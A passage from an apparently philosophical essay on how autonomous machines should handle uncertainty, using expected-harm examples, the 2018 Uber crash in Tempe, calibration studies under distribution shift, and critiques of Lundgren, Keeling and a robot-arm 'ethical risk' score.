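With the values used earlier (100 for a cure, 90 for relief and −100 for death), drug B has an expected value of 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100, where p is the probability that it is the cure. This exceeds the 90 for relief only if p is above 95%. A doctor who treats her best guess as certain would prescribe B as soon as p passed 50%, so she makes the wrong choice whenever p is between 50% and 95%. Above 95%, she would prescribe B even if she accounted for the uncertainty.

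The size of that gap depends on the stakes, and acting on the best guess does the most damage when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If the wrong drug left the patient at 80 instead of killing him, drug B would be worth 80 + 20p, which exceeds 90 when p is above 50%. Acting on the best guess would then never lead to the wrong prescription.

The case shows that the right choice, given Jill's evidence, depends on the less likely possibilities too. It doesn't prove that she should maximise expected value, because a rule of avoiding the worst possible result would also lead her to choose drug A, as would several other rules.

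Some consequentialists accept this and keep part of the Objective View, holding that we ought to do what is best in fact but ought to *try* to do what has the highest expected value. For machines the difference hardly matters, because nobody can program a car to do whatever will turn out best. Utilitarians often turn to expected utility because nobody can foresee all the results of an action. Feldman argues that this doesn't solve their problem, because people who can't foresee the results usually can't list them all with probabilities either. A planner with three options and two possible objects can calculate expected utility easily, but only because someone has already given it a short list of possibilities.

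### The bag and the child

In the running example, the car's software puts the probability that the object in the lane is a bag at 99% and the probability that it is a child at 1%.

| Action | Harm if the object is certainly a bag | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 |
| Slow gently | 0 | 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 |
| Brake hard | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |

If the planner treats the object as certainly a bag, keeping speed and slowing gently both have zero expected harm, so even a slight preference for arriving sooner makes the car keep its speed. If the planner instead accounts for the chance that the object is something else, expected harm favours slowing gently.

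Over 10,000 such encounters, 100 of the objects would be children. Keeping speed would cause a total harm of 10,000, and slowing gently would cause 4,000. Braking hard every time would protect all 100 children but injure people in about 3,000 rear-end collisions, for a total harm of 15,000. The car can therefore take the possibility of a child into account without braking as hard as it would for a known child.

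The 1% example understates the harm of acting on the best guess. At 49%, the most likely object is still a bag, so a planner that acts on its best guess keeps its speed, with an expected harm of 49, compared with 1.5 for braking hard. At 51%, the same planner brakes hard. A planner that minimizes expected harm would switch from slowing gently to braking hard at a much lower probability, 1.5 ÷ 40 = 3.75%.

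Engineers could avoid much of this without probabilities by programming the car to slow down for everything in its lane. In this example, that gives the same result as minimising expected harm, but the car would also slow for every leaf and puddle. Engineers could instead have it brake whenever the classifier gives "child" a probability above 4%, but that rule would use the uncertainty estimate.

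### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, when its radar first detected her.

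| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
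| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. It also assumed a typical goal for each kind of object. A vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would normally continue along that lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. These label changes repeatedly erased the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

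Uber's software accounted for some uncertainty by generating several possible paths for each object, but those paths depended on the object's current label. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman the car struck as one.

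The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her during it. When the delay ended, the software could not prevent the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

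The delay was a crude response to uncertainty. The car waited because an alarm might be false, as if a false alarm and a missed pedestrian were about equally bad.

An uncertainty estimate could have made a difference earlier. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had labelled the object a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and a planner that treated these changes as a sign of doubt could have started to brake. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was then a little under 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, even within the software's own limits on braking. Slowing gently might have been enough. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking with 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17, because its lower speed gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

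Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory safety system to avoid conflicts with its own software, including radar interference. This makes it harder to blame the crash on the lack of an uncertainty estimate, since an ordinary safety feature might have prevented it. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on, removed the one-second delay, retained an object's history when its label changed, and let the software predict that pedestrians would cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Of the four changes, only predicting crossings outside crosswalks resembles representing uncertainty, since it adds a possibility that the software had left out.

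The NTSB found that the probable cause was the distraction of the operator, who was there to take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend before the crash site. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks poorly and for not supervising its operators well enough. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona didn't oversee testing sufficiently.

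Lundgren cites the crash when he argues that the right speed for a vehicle depends on how reliably it can identify and avoid things near its path. The NTSB's timeline supports this, but it can't show how much an uncertainty estimate would have helped, because so many other safeguards failed at the same time.

### Would a warning have been enough?

The idea that uncertainty estimates could prevent such failures predates the Tempe crash. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) discussed two earlier cases. In May 2016, an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and someone died. In the other, an image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal wrote that if the algorithms had assigned high uncertainty to these mistakes, the systems might have made better decisions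 and would "likely avoid disaster".

The claim appears in their introduction as a reason for doing the research, but their experiments don't test it, because no vehicle in them had to make a decision. They trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene and to estimate how far away things were. Modelling uncertainty improved performance by 1 to 3%, partly because the networks learned to give less weight to noisy training data.

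The claim is true only if the uncertainty is high when the prediction is wrong. Kendall and Gal give some support for this with an image in which the network fails to mark out a footpath. Its epistemic uncertainty (from what the model hasn't learned) is high there, but its aleatoric uncertainty (from noise in the data) is not. They also argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone can't identify images unlike the training data, so an engineer who modelled only one kind could miss the mistake. It isn't obvious which kind would have revealed the trailer, because the network might have seen few such trailers, or there might have been too little contrast between the trailer and the sky.

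The planner also has to respond well and in time. At Tempe, doubt about the object was visible for several seconds, and the software responded by restarting its predictions. Adding an uncertainty score would have changed nothing unless engineers had also connected it to the brakes. More recent work connects uncertainty to planning, with modest gains. Ryu and colleagues, for example, reported a rise of 2.6 points on difficult driving scenes. These gains were measured on benchmarks, so they don't show that an uncertainty estimate would have prevented either death.

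### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

A fair test would put the same car in the same situation with and without an uncertainty estimate. Thornton (2018) came close to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, using a simulation based on a road at Stanford University. A large parked vehicle blocks the car's lane and hides a pedestrian standing in the crosswalk beyond. The car has to steer round the vehicle and then give way to the pedestrian.

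Thornton compared three ways of choosing the speed. An "oracle" was always given the pedestrian's position, which an ordinary car would not have. A baseline controller measured how much of the ground ahead was out of view and slowed in proportion. The third, a POMDP, started with a 50% probability that someone was crossing and updated it using the amount of hidden ground and the output of a pedestrian detector.

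The oracle car stopped for the pedestrian. The baseline car slowed down as it passed the parked vehicle, but sped up again as more of the road came into view and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP car slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to steer round it. Thornton ended the simulation there and judged the car too conservative. When the pedestrian was in plain view, the baseline car stopped correctly, while the POMDP car barely got round the parked vehicle before it also stopped at the crosswalk.

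This is only a partial test of premise 1. The baseline also responds to uncertainty, because it slows down when it can't see. But it represents only how much ground is hidden, and not the possibility that a person is standing there, so it has no reason to stay slow once the view improves. The near miss is what one would expect from leaving that possibility out. Still, the POMDP car avoided the pedestrian by failing to get anywhere near her. Thornton described the results as preliminary, and single runs can't show how often either car would hit someone. (Researchers in Munich have since run larger simulations, which mainly concern who bears the risk.)

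In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) developed a POMDP controller for the same kind of crossing and tested it on a real car on a closed course. They started from safety, legality and mobility, the values by which the public would probably judge such a car.

Other researchers have used POMDPs to keep cars from being too cautious. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) says that current systems relying on automatic emergency braking are often overly conservative, and combines such a system with a POMDP that accounts for uncertainty about where pedestrians are. *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, 2018) demonstrates ways to compute such plans efficiently for city streets where obstacles block part of the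 view. Thornton's next step was to improve the POMDP, especially its model of sensor readings. Her simulated car may therefore have got stuck because of how she set up the controller, rather than because it used probabilities.

### The machine that never moves

A serious objection to representing uncertainty is that it can leave a machine unable to act. On a busy street, anyone might step off the kerb at any moment, so a car that allows for every such possibility will never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Acting on a single best guess at least lets the car complete its journey.

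Weighing possibilities by their probability helps because it gives very unlikely accidents very little weight, but it isn't enough if the planner counts only injuries. A parked car would then have an expected harm of almost zero, and no journey's could be lower. In the running example, slowing gently has a lower expected harm than keeping speed for any probability of a child above zero, even one in a billion.

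Thornton's controller had a milder form of this problem. It received 100 points for reaching the end of the route, lost 50 for failing to give way and lost 5 for going too fast while it couldn't see a pedestrian. The 100 points were meant to encourage the car to finish the route, but it lost no points for waiting. Thornton attributes the stuck car partly to uncertainty about the pedestrian and partly to the steering software, which planned less far ahead at low speeds and so couldn't find a way round.

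The reply to the objection is to put a price on delay. Suppose that slowing gently costs d units of delay, on the same scale as the harms. If p is the probability of a child, then:

- cost of keeping speed = 100p
- cost of slowing gently = 40p + d

Slowing gently is better when p is greater than d ÷ 60. At a probability of 1%, the car should slow if d is less than 0.6 and keep its speed if d is greater.

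These units are easier to judge when converted into time. If slowing down delays one passenger by three seconds, and that delay counts as 0.6 units of harm, then each second counts as 0.2 units. The harm of hitting the child at full speed, 100 units, therefore equals 500 seconds of delay. Driving on would be justified only if hitting a child mattered less than about eight minutes of someone's time, which nobody would defend. If the harm instead equals 10 million seconds of delay, or about 116 days, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a child is above one in two million.

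A car that slows for an uncertain object can still make progress. Slowing down gives its cameras more time to identify it, and once the object is clearly a bag, the probability may fall below the threshold and the car can speed up. If a parked vehicle blocks the view, waiting may reveal nothing new, so the planner also has to weigh the remaining risk against the value of finishing the journey. Delay can be dangerous too, for example if the passenger is on the way to hospital or if a stopped car causes a collision behind it.

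No sensor can determine how much weight a machine should give to delay. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, treats mobility as a value to balance against safety and legality, and designed the crosswalk controller in two rounds. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the usual debate about whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash distracts from design choices that matter far more morally. The weight given to delay seems a good example of such a choice, since it affects every journey.

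A machine that acts on its best guess still implicitly weighs one outcome against another. In the running example, a car that acts this way keeps its speed even when there is a 49% chance of a child ahead. If slowing down would delay its passenger by three seconds, keeping its speed makes sense only if hitting the child is no worse than a delay of about ten seconds.

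## When the estimates are wrong, incomplete or costly to improve

### One per cent or five

Premise 2 requires the machine's estimates to be accurate and complete enough. In the running example, braking hard is better than slowing gently if the chance of a child is above 3.75%, so an estimate is accurate enough if it falls on the same side of 3.75% as the true rate. If the classifier gives 0.1% when the true rate is 3%, it is wrong by a factor of thirty, but the car still correctly slows gently. An estimate of 3% when the true rate is 4.5% is wrong by a factor of only 1.5, but it makes the car slow gently when it should brake hard.

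Now suppose that the classifier gives "child, 1%" to objects that turn out to be children 5% of the time.

| Action | Expected harm if the chance is 1% | Expected harm if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Slow gently | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Brake hard | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The planner uses the 1% figures, so the car slows gently. In 10,000 such encounters, 500 of the objects would be children. Slowing gently would cause total harm of 20,000, all of it to the children, while braking hard would cause 15,000, all of it from rear-end injuries.

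This failure is hard to detect. The car looks careful because it slows down for something that is very probably a bag. An engineer who checks its records will find that the planner calculated correctly, because the only error is in the 1% estimate. Passengers and regulators may also trust such a car more than one that plainly ignores unlikely dangers, and so take longer to look for the fault.

### Unfamiliar conditions

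Calibration checks and corrections hold only for conditions like those in which engineers collected the labelled cases. Researchers call a change in these conditions distribution shift. Rain, a new city or a dirty camera lens can cause it.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They measured each method's expected calibration error (ECE) on all 80 distorted versions.

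| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Softmax, recalibrated on clean images | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on clean images didn't usually carry over to distorted ones. For predicting clicks on advertisements, recalibration raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) on shifted data from 0.097 to 0.113.

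Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that included sequences from 60 classes they had not been trained on. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

These results are seven years old, and newer methods have improved on some of them. For example, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of distortion on two sets of small images. But in recent experiments, estimates still get worse when conditions change.

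Conformal prediction's guarantee also assumes that new cases are like the old ones. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* used 1,000 clean photographs to set the threshold for sets meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, then tested it on noisy versions of 49,000 others. The sets contained the true answer 87% of the time at the mildest level of noise and 50% at the most severe.

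Corrected versions of conformal prediction allow for changed conditions, but they give less precise answers. With mild motion blur, the standard sets had a median size of 1.8 categories out of 1,000 and contained the true answer 87.4% of the time. One corrected version raised that rate to 96.0%, with a median size of 6.8 categories. Another reached 96.7%, but in about a third of the trials its threshold was so loose that the sets included all 1,000 categories. Under severe distortion, all the versions deteriorated. Engineers also have to decide in advance how large a shift to allow for, without knowing how much conditions will change.

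Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) ran a good test for driving in *Query2Uncertainty*. They studied software that locates and labels objects around a car, with one version using cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They recalibrated both versions on ordinary driving data, then applied ten kinds of simulated sensor corruption at three levels of severity. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the software's confidence and how often its detections were correct.

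| | Ordinary data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, uncorrected | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Camera, recalibrated | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Lidar, uncorrected | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Lidar, recalibrated | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Recalibration helped a lot, but corrupting the data more than doubled the remaining error for the camera and nearly quadrupled it for the lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues then made the correction depend on how closely an object's internal features resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data, so that the software becomes less confident about unfamiliar objects. This reduced the errors on corrupted data only slightly, to 7.2 and 6.9. It helped more when they trained the camera version in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

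Most detections have much higher confidence than "child, 1%", so that estimate isn't necessarily off by the average gap of 7 points. Still, in the running example, the choice between slowing and braking depends on a difference of less than 3 points.

It is also hard to predict which method will work well. Ensembles did best in the 2019 comparison, but here they did slightly worse than no correction, even on ordinary data. Each of the six networks produced its own set of boxes around objects, and the software that combined the sets tended to merge small neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

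Moving to a new city does not always change a predictor's errors much. When *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compared a crude constant-speed predictor in Boston and Singapore, 90% of its errors were below 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. Those errors depend on how vehicles move and hardly at all on which city they are in. They would presumably increase more in a place where drivers turn more often than in one that merely looks different.

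*ControlledShifts* (2026) notes that learned path predictors generally perform worse in situations their training data covered poorly. It adds that the field lacks standard tests of how much worse, and proposes a set.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar conditions directly. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) points out that uncertainty estimates are a weak basis for this because they depend on the model's calibration, which is itself in doubt. In its method, the model predicts part of a path that the car's sensors have already recorded. The software then compares the prediction with the recording and computes how strongly training on the error would change the model's weights. The method reportedly detects new cities, changed weather and unusual turning. Such a warning can't establish whether the chance of a child is 1% or 5%, but it could be a reason for the planner not to rely on the 1%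 estimate.

### Facts the machine cannot sense

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities may not be enough, because the machine may lack a fact that matters. Lundgren argues for this by supposing that we know the correct moral theory, in the sense of what would be right given all the facts, and can program a machine to apply it without error. Suppose also that three kinds of fact, A, B and C, can matter morally, but the machine senses only A and B. It will treat two situations alike if they differ only in C, even when that difference matters. It will also treat situations that differ in A and B differently when they are morally equivalent overall, perhaps because C makes up for the difference.

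His illustration comes from the debate about whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. Suppose that a car must hit either a child or a grandmother, and that the right choice in the circumstances is to spare the grandmother. Suppose too that if the second person were an ordinary adult, it would be right to spare the child. A car that can't tell grandmothers from other adults will spare the child. It has applied the right rule to the wrong case. (The ranking of people is only a stipulation, and nothing depends on whether it is plausible.)

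An uncertainty estimate can reduce this problem. A car that cannot sense C can still assign it a probability, as Thornton's controller did for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. But this works only if the designers have thought of C and have some idea how common it is. Lundgren notes that a relevant fact may be impossible to predict from the available data. He also thinks false data and facts nobody has thought of can't be handled like ordinary risks. This is part of his dispute with the philosopher Geoff Keeling over how ethics should deal with uncertainty.

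A version of the running example shows what a missing fact can cost even when the probabilities are right on average. Suppose that one in ten of the small objects lies near a school, where 5.5% of them are children, and that the rest lie elsewhere, where 0.5% are. Overall, 1% are children. A car without a map of schools gives every object 1%, which is perfectly calibrated, and always slows gently, with an expected harm of 0.4. A car with the map would brake hard near schools and slow gently elsewhere:

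0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.005 × 40) = 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.33

So the map prevents more than a sixth of the harm.

The car without the map did not decide wrongly given the evidence it had. But its engineers could have known that children are more common near schools, and they chose not to include the map. The ethical question is therefore about the car's design rather than its choice. Lundgren similarly concludes that asking what a machine ought to do includes asking how people ought to build it.

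Lundgren had earlier complained, in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (2020), that philosophers skip this question, a mistake he calls the "science-fiction presumption". Derek Leben's algorithm for unavoidable crashes, for example, assumes that a car could estimate each person's likelihood of survival in each possible outcome. Patrick Lin discussed a car that must choose between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother. Lundgren argues that this choice would require instant face recognition and access to personal records.

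The objection to Lin seems overstated, since a camera image might be enough to tell an eight-year-old from an 80-year-old, though not whether the older woman has grandchildren. The objection to Leben is stronger and bears directly on premise 2. Leben's car represents uncertainty in great detail, but nobody has shown how it would get accurate survival probabilities. The detectors that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested in 2026 sort everything on the road into ten categories, and even their confidence scores for those categories needed correcting.

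Lundgren argues that a rule written for a machine with one set of abilities is very little help in deciding what a machine with other abilities should do. This answers the possible objection that an idealised case still shows us what to aim for. If a car must spare whoever is less likely to survive but can't estimate survival, its designers have to choose a substitute, such as size or apparent age, and the original argument doesn't help them judge that substitute.

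### What it costs to know more

Lundgren returns to the grandmother example to show that adding sensors and data to fill in missing facts creates its own problems. Suppose the right choice really does depend on whether someone is a grandmother. A car could guess from an image by checking whether the person is female and looks old, but some grandmothers are young and many old women have no grandchildren. Face recognition linked to a database of family records would be far more accurate, but it would also make every car part of a mass surveillance system.

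He calls this the input-selection problem. Designers have to decide which inputs a machine needs to decide correctly with enough certainty, how much certainty is enough, and which harms from collecting and using those inputs are acceptable in return. These decisions depend on each other. If face recognition is unacceptable, for example, designers have to accept more uncertainty about who is in the road or look for another way to reduce it.

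Besides the expense, Lundgren discusses how improving the estimates can take time and reduce privacy and transparency. Privacy is at risk even when the data seem harmless. He cites research that used people's Facebook likes to predict their political leanings, their sexuality and whether their parents separated before they were 21. A car's cameras also record passers-by, who don't benefit from the journey and can't practically opt out.

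Extra inputs usually make a model larger and harder to understand, which matters when someone wants to contest a decision or investigators need to trace a crash back to its cause. They also take time to process. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a system that would make a better choice given enough time may make a worse one when it has to act.

Lundgren says that these drawbacks are common but not inevitable, and gives a chess program as a case where they hardly arise.

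The loss of privacy depends mostly on the kind of input. Maps of schools and sensors that measure how wet the road is don't identify anyone. Cameras do record identifiable people, but a car only needs to locate pedestrians, not identify them, and the manufacturer can choose whether to keep the footage. The loss of privacy from collecting training data seems harder to avoid. If a classifier performs badly on children in heavy rain, someone probably has to record them in those conditions or simulate them well enough to train the classifier.

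As Lundgren accepts, it is only a rule of thumb that extra inputs make a system less transparent. People usually need to understand the system's decision, and an extra input can make a decision easier to explain. For example, "the car braked because it was near a school" is clearer than an account of the camera's pixel values.

Some processing time is unavoidable, but the amount varies widely. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how familiar an object is. On a data-centre chip, the more accurate one took 9 milliseconds and the other 0.6. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel 18 centimetres during the slower calculation and about 1 centimetre during the faster one. The slower method reduced the calibration error of the camera version from 7.4 to 7.2 points, which seems too small an improvement to justify even that short delay. Engineers can also save time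 by running the networks of an ensemble in parallel, if they pay for the hardware.

All of these are drawbacks of reducing uncertainty, and a machine can represent uncertainty without reducing it. Recalibration requires labelled cases but no new sensor, and it removed well over half of the error on ordinary data in both versions of the detector. A car that can't tell a child from a bag can also slow down instead of identifying the object, which protects the passer-by's privacy but delays the passenger. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often it happens and how long it lasts, but a planner that acts on its best guess doesn't have this option.

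Lundgren recommends that designers first settle the goal, then list the technical options, work out what each would cost, and ask how much the extra certainty is worth, taking time limits into account throughout. He asks, for example, how important it is to know that a probability lies between 0.99 and 1 when one already knows that it lies between 0.8 and 1. The benefit of the map of schools was 0.07 fewer units of harm per encounter. A second map that changed none of the car's choices would have no value for planning, however much uncertainty it removed.

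### An "ethical risk" score

Designers who can't remove doubt sometimes add it to a risk score, so that a machine becomes more cautious when it is unsure. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, do this for a robot arm. Their governor is a program that checks each task before the arm carries it out. A small language model, trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, reads a written description of the task and outputs two probabilities, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The governor then computes

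ethical risk = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − the larger probability) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities)

If the result reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead. The second term measures the classifier's uncertainty, and the third is supposed to add its "dispersion".

For two probabilities that add up to 1, the variance is the square of their distance from 0.5. This gives the following scores:

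| p(safe), p(unsafe) | Unsafe term | Uncertainty term | Variance term | Ethical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.112 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The variance term is zero when the classifier is completely uncertain and grows with the classifier's confidence, so it counteracts the uncertainty term beside it. If the purpose is to make the robot more cautious when in doubt, the variance term has the wrong sign.

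Some software uses a formula for variance that gives twice these values for two numbers. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut don't specify which formula they used, but they report scores of up to about 0.67, and scores calculated as in the table can't exceed 0.65. With the doubled variance, the three scores become 0.144, 0.400 and 0.624. The uncertainty and variance terms then add a total of 0.10 both when the classifier is split 50–50 and when it is completely certain.

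Changing the sign wouldn't fix the main problem. With only two categories, every term in the formula depends on p(unsafe) alone, and the score always rises when p(unsafe) rises. A threshold of 0.40 on the score therefore stops exactly the tasks with a p(unsafe) of at least 50%, and any other threshold corresponds to some other cut-off on p(unsafe). The governor would make the same decisions if its designers deleted the other two terms and adjusted the threshold. To lead to different decisions, the score would need information that p(unsafe) doesn't contain, such as how much several networks disagree.

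The probability itself isn't very reliable either. In tests, the classifier was right about 73% of the time and passed 419 of 1,285 unsafe tasks as acceptable, about a third. During training, its average loss on examples outside the training set rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a model that always answered 50–50 would score 0.69, so the classifier had probably become much too confident. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge that it overfitted, but describe the result as consistent with a conservative safety filter. A conservative filter should err towards false alarms, but the share of unsafe tasks this one passed was larger than the share of safe tasks it stopped.

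The governor also lacks some inputs it needs. It receives a description of the task but no data from the workspace, so it can't detect when someone has put a hand under the arm. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut intend it to work alongside ordinary safety controls, have tested it only in simulation, and plan to add cameras and proximity sensing.

### When a flawed estimate is better than none

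A defender of premise 2 can reply that estimates don't have to be perfect, because treating a 5% chance of a child as 1% is still better than treating it as zero, as a machine that acts on its best guess would. This holds in the running example, where the wrong estimate still leads the car to slow gently. Slowing gently lowers the expected harm from 5.0 to 2.0, which is close to the 1.5 from braking hard.

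But the reply doesn't hold for every error. Leaving aside the cost of delay, and assuming that "bag" remains the best guess, the possibilities are:

| Estimated chance of a child | What the car does | When this is better than keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Keeps speed | Never, since it is the same action |
| Above zero and below 3.75% | Slows gently | Whenever the true chance is above zero |
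| Above 3.75% | Brakes hard | When the true chance is above 1.5% |

In this example, an underestimate can lose most or all of the benefit of representing uncertainty, but it never makes the car do worse than one that acts on its best guess. An overestimate can make it do worse. If the classifier gives 5% when the true rate is 1%, the car brakes hard, with an expected harm of 1.5, while keeping its speed would have an expected harm of 1.0. Once delay counts as a harm, needless slowing can also do net harm.

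A flawed estimate is better than none if it usually moves the machine towards the action that an accurate estimate would favour, without overshooting too far or too often. Large errors are harmless when the alternatives differ greatly in value, but near a threshold a small error can change the action. Even on corrupted data, the recalibrated detectors of Beemelmanns and colleagues had smaller calibration errors than the uncorrected ones had on ordinary data. This is mildly encouraging for unfamiliar conditions, but it concerns the detectors' probabilities and doesn't measure the decisions a car would make with them. A correction can also make estimates worse, as it did on the advertising data of Ovadia and colleagues.

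The reply also depends on the estimate replacing a best guess rather than a better safeguard. Suppose a car slows for every object in its lane, but its engineers drop this rule because a new classifier can supply probabilities. In fog, the classifier assigns zero probability to an object being a child, so the car keeps its speed. If the true probability is 5%, the expected harm is 5.0, compared with 2.0 under the old rule.

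## How to choose once the probabilities are known

Even if the 1% in the running example is exactly right and the planner has overlooked nothing, it still has to use that number to choose a speed. Premise 3 is that its rule for doing so weighs the possibilities rightly. Philosophers disagree about what the right rule is, and about whether choosing it is a question for ethics or only for the theory of rational choice.

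### The two-step view and its critics

In what Lundgren calls the standard approach, people first settle what would be right in idealised cases, where everyone knows what each action will lead to. They then use a theory of rational choice to decide how to act when they don't know. Lundgren finds this view in earlier work by Geoff Keeling, who thought that ethics should first settle how good or bad each outcome is, which is its utility, and that the machine should then maximise expected utility. Expected utility works like expected harm, with utilities in place of harms. If an outcome's utility is minus its harm, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected harm.

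The view depends on two claims. The first is that every moral question about a risky choice reduces to questions about definite outcomes, such as how much worse it is to run over a child than to give a driver a sore neck. The second is that once people have answered those questions, the theory of choice used for betting and insurance also works for morality. Kolker and colleagues cite the philosopher J. E. Altham's suggestion that beliefs like these explain why moral theorists say so little about uncertainty.

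The view also makes sense of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Such cases leave out uncertainty so that only the values remain. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling rejects four arguments that trolley cases have little or no relevance to driverless cars.

Nyholm and Smids, who are among the critics, point out in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that a real vehicle always has to work with estimates. Lundgren says this could mean only that the probabilities have to go into the calculation, which Keeling can accept. But Lundgren thinks they probably mean the stronger claim that imposing a risk needs its own moral evaluation, because they cite Hansson, who holds that view. Lundgren also accepts the stronger claim.

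The critics' main premise is that some moral questions arise only under uncertainty, such as whether people have a right not to be put at risk, even if other considerations can outweigh it, and whether it matters who benefits from the risk. These questions don't arise in an idealised case, where it is certain whether the car will hit someone. Lundgren adds that the answers depend on the context, as the right speed for a car does, so he thinks people have to judge them in each situation.

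The main premise seems right. Suppose one driver passes a school carefully and another passes it with his eyes shut, and neither hits anyone. The outcomes are the same, yet many people would say that the second driver wronged the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is awkward for expected utility theory, in which the utility of an outcome can't depend on how likely the alternatives were. A defender could redescribe the second outcome as "nobody hurt, but thirty children endangered" and give it a lower utility. That would keep the formula, but somebody would have to decide how bad it is to endanger a child who comes to no harm, which is the separate moral evaluation that the critics wanted.

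The claim about context is less well supported. Lundgren mentions but sets aside the intermediate view that risk needs moral evaluation, but that people can do this evaluation once, in general terms. That view suits machines quite well, since engineers have to write the rule before the car encounters the situation, and the rule can take features of the context as inputs.

Lundgren also notes that Keeling seems to have taken a different position in his later doctoral thesis, so the two-step view may not be his settled opinion.

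### Goodall's case for risk management

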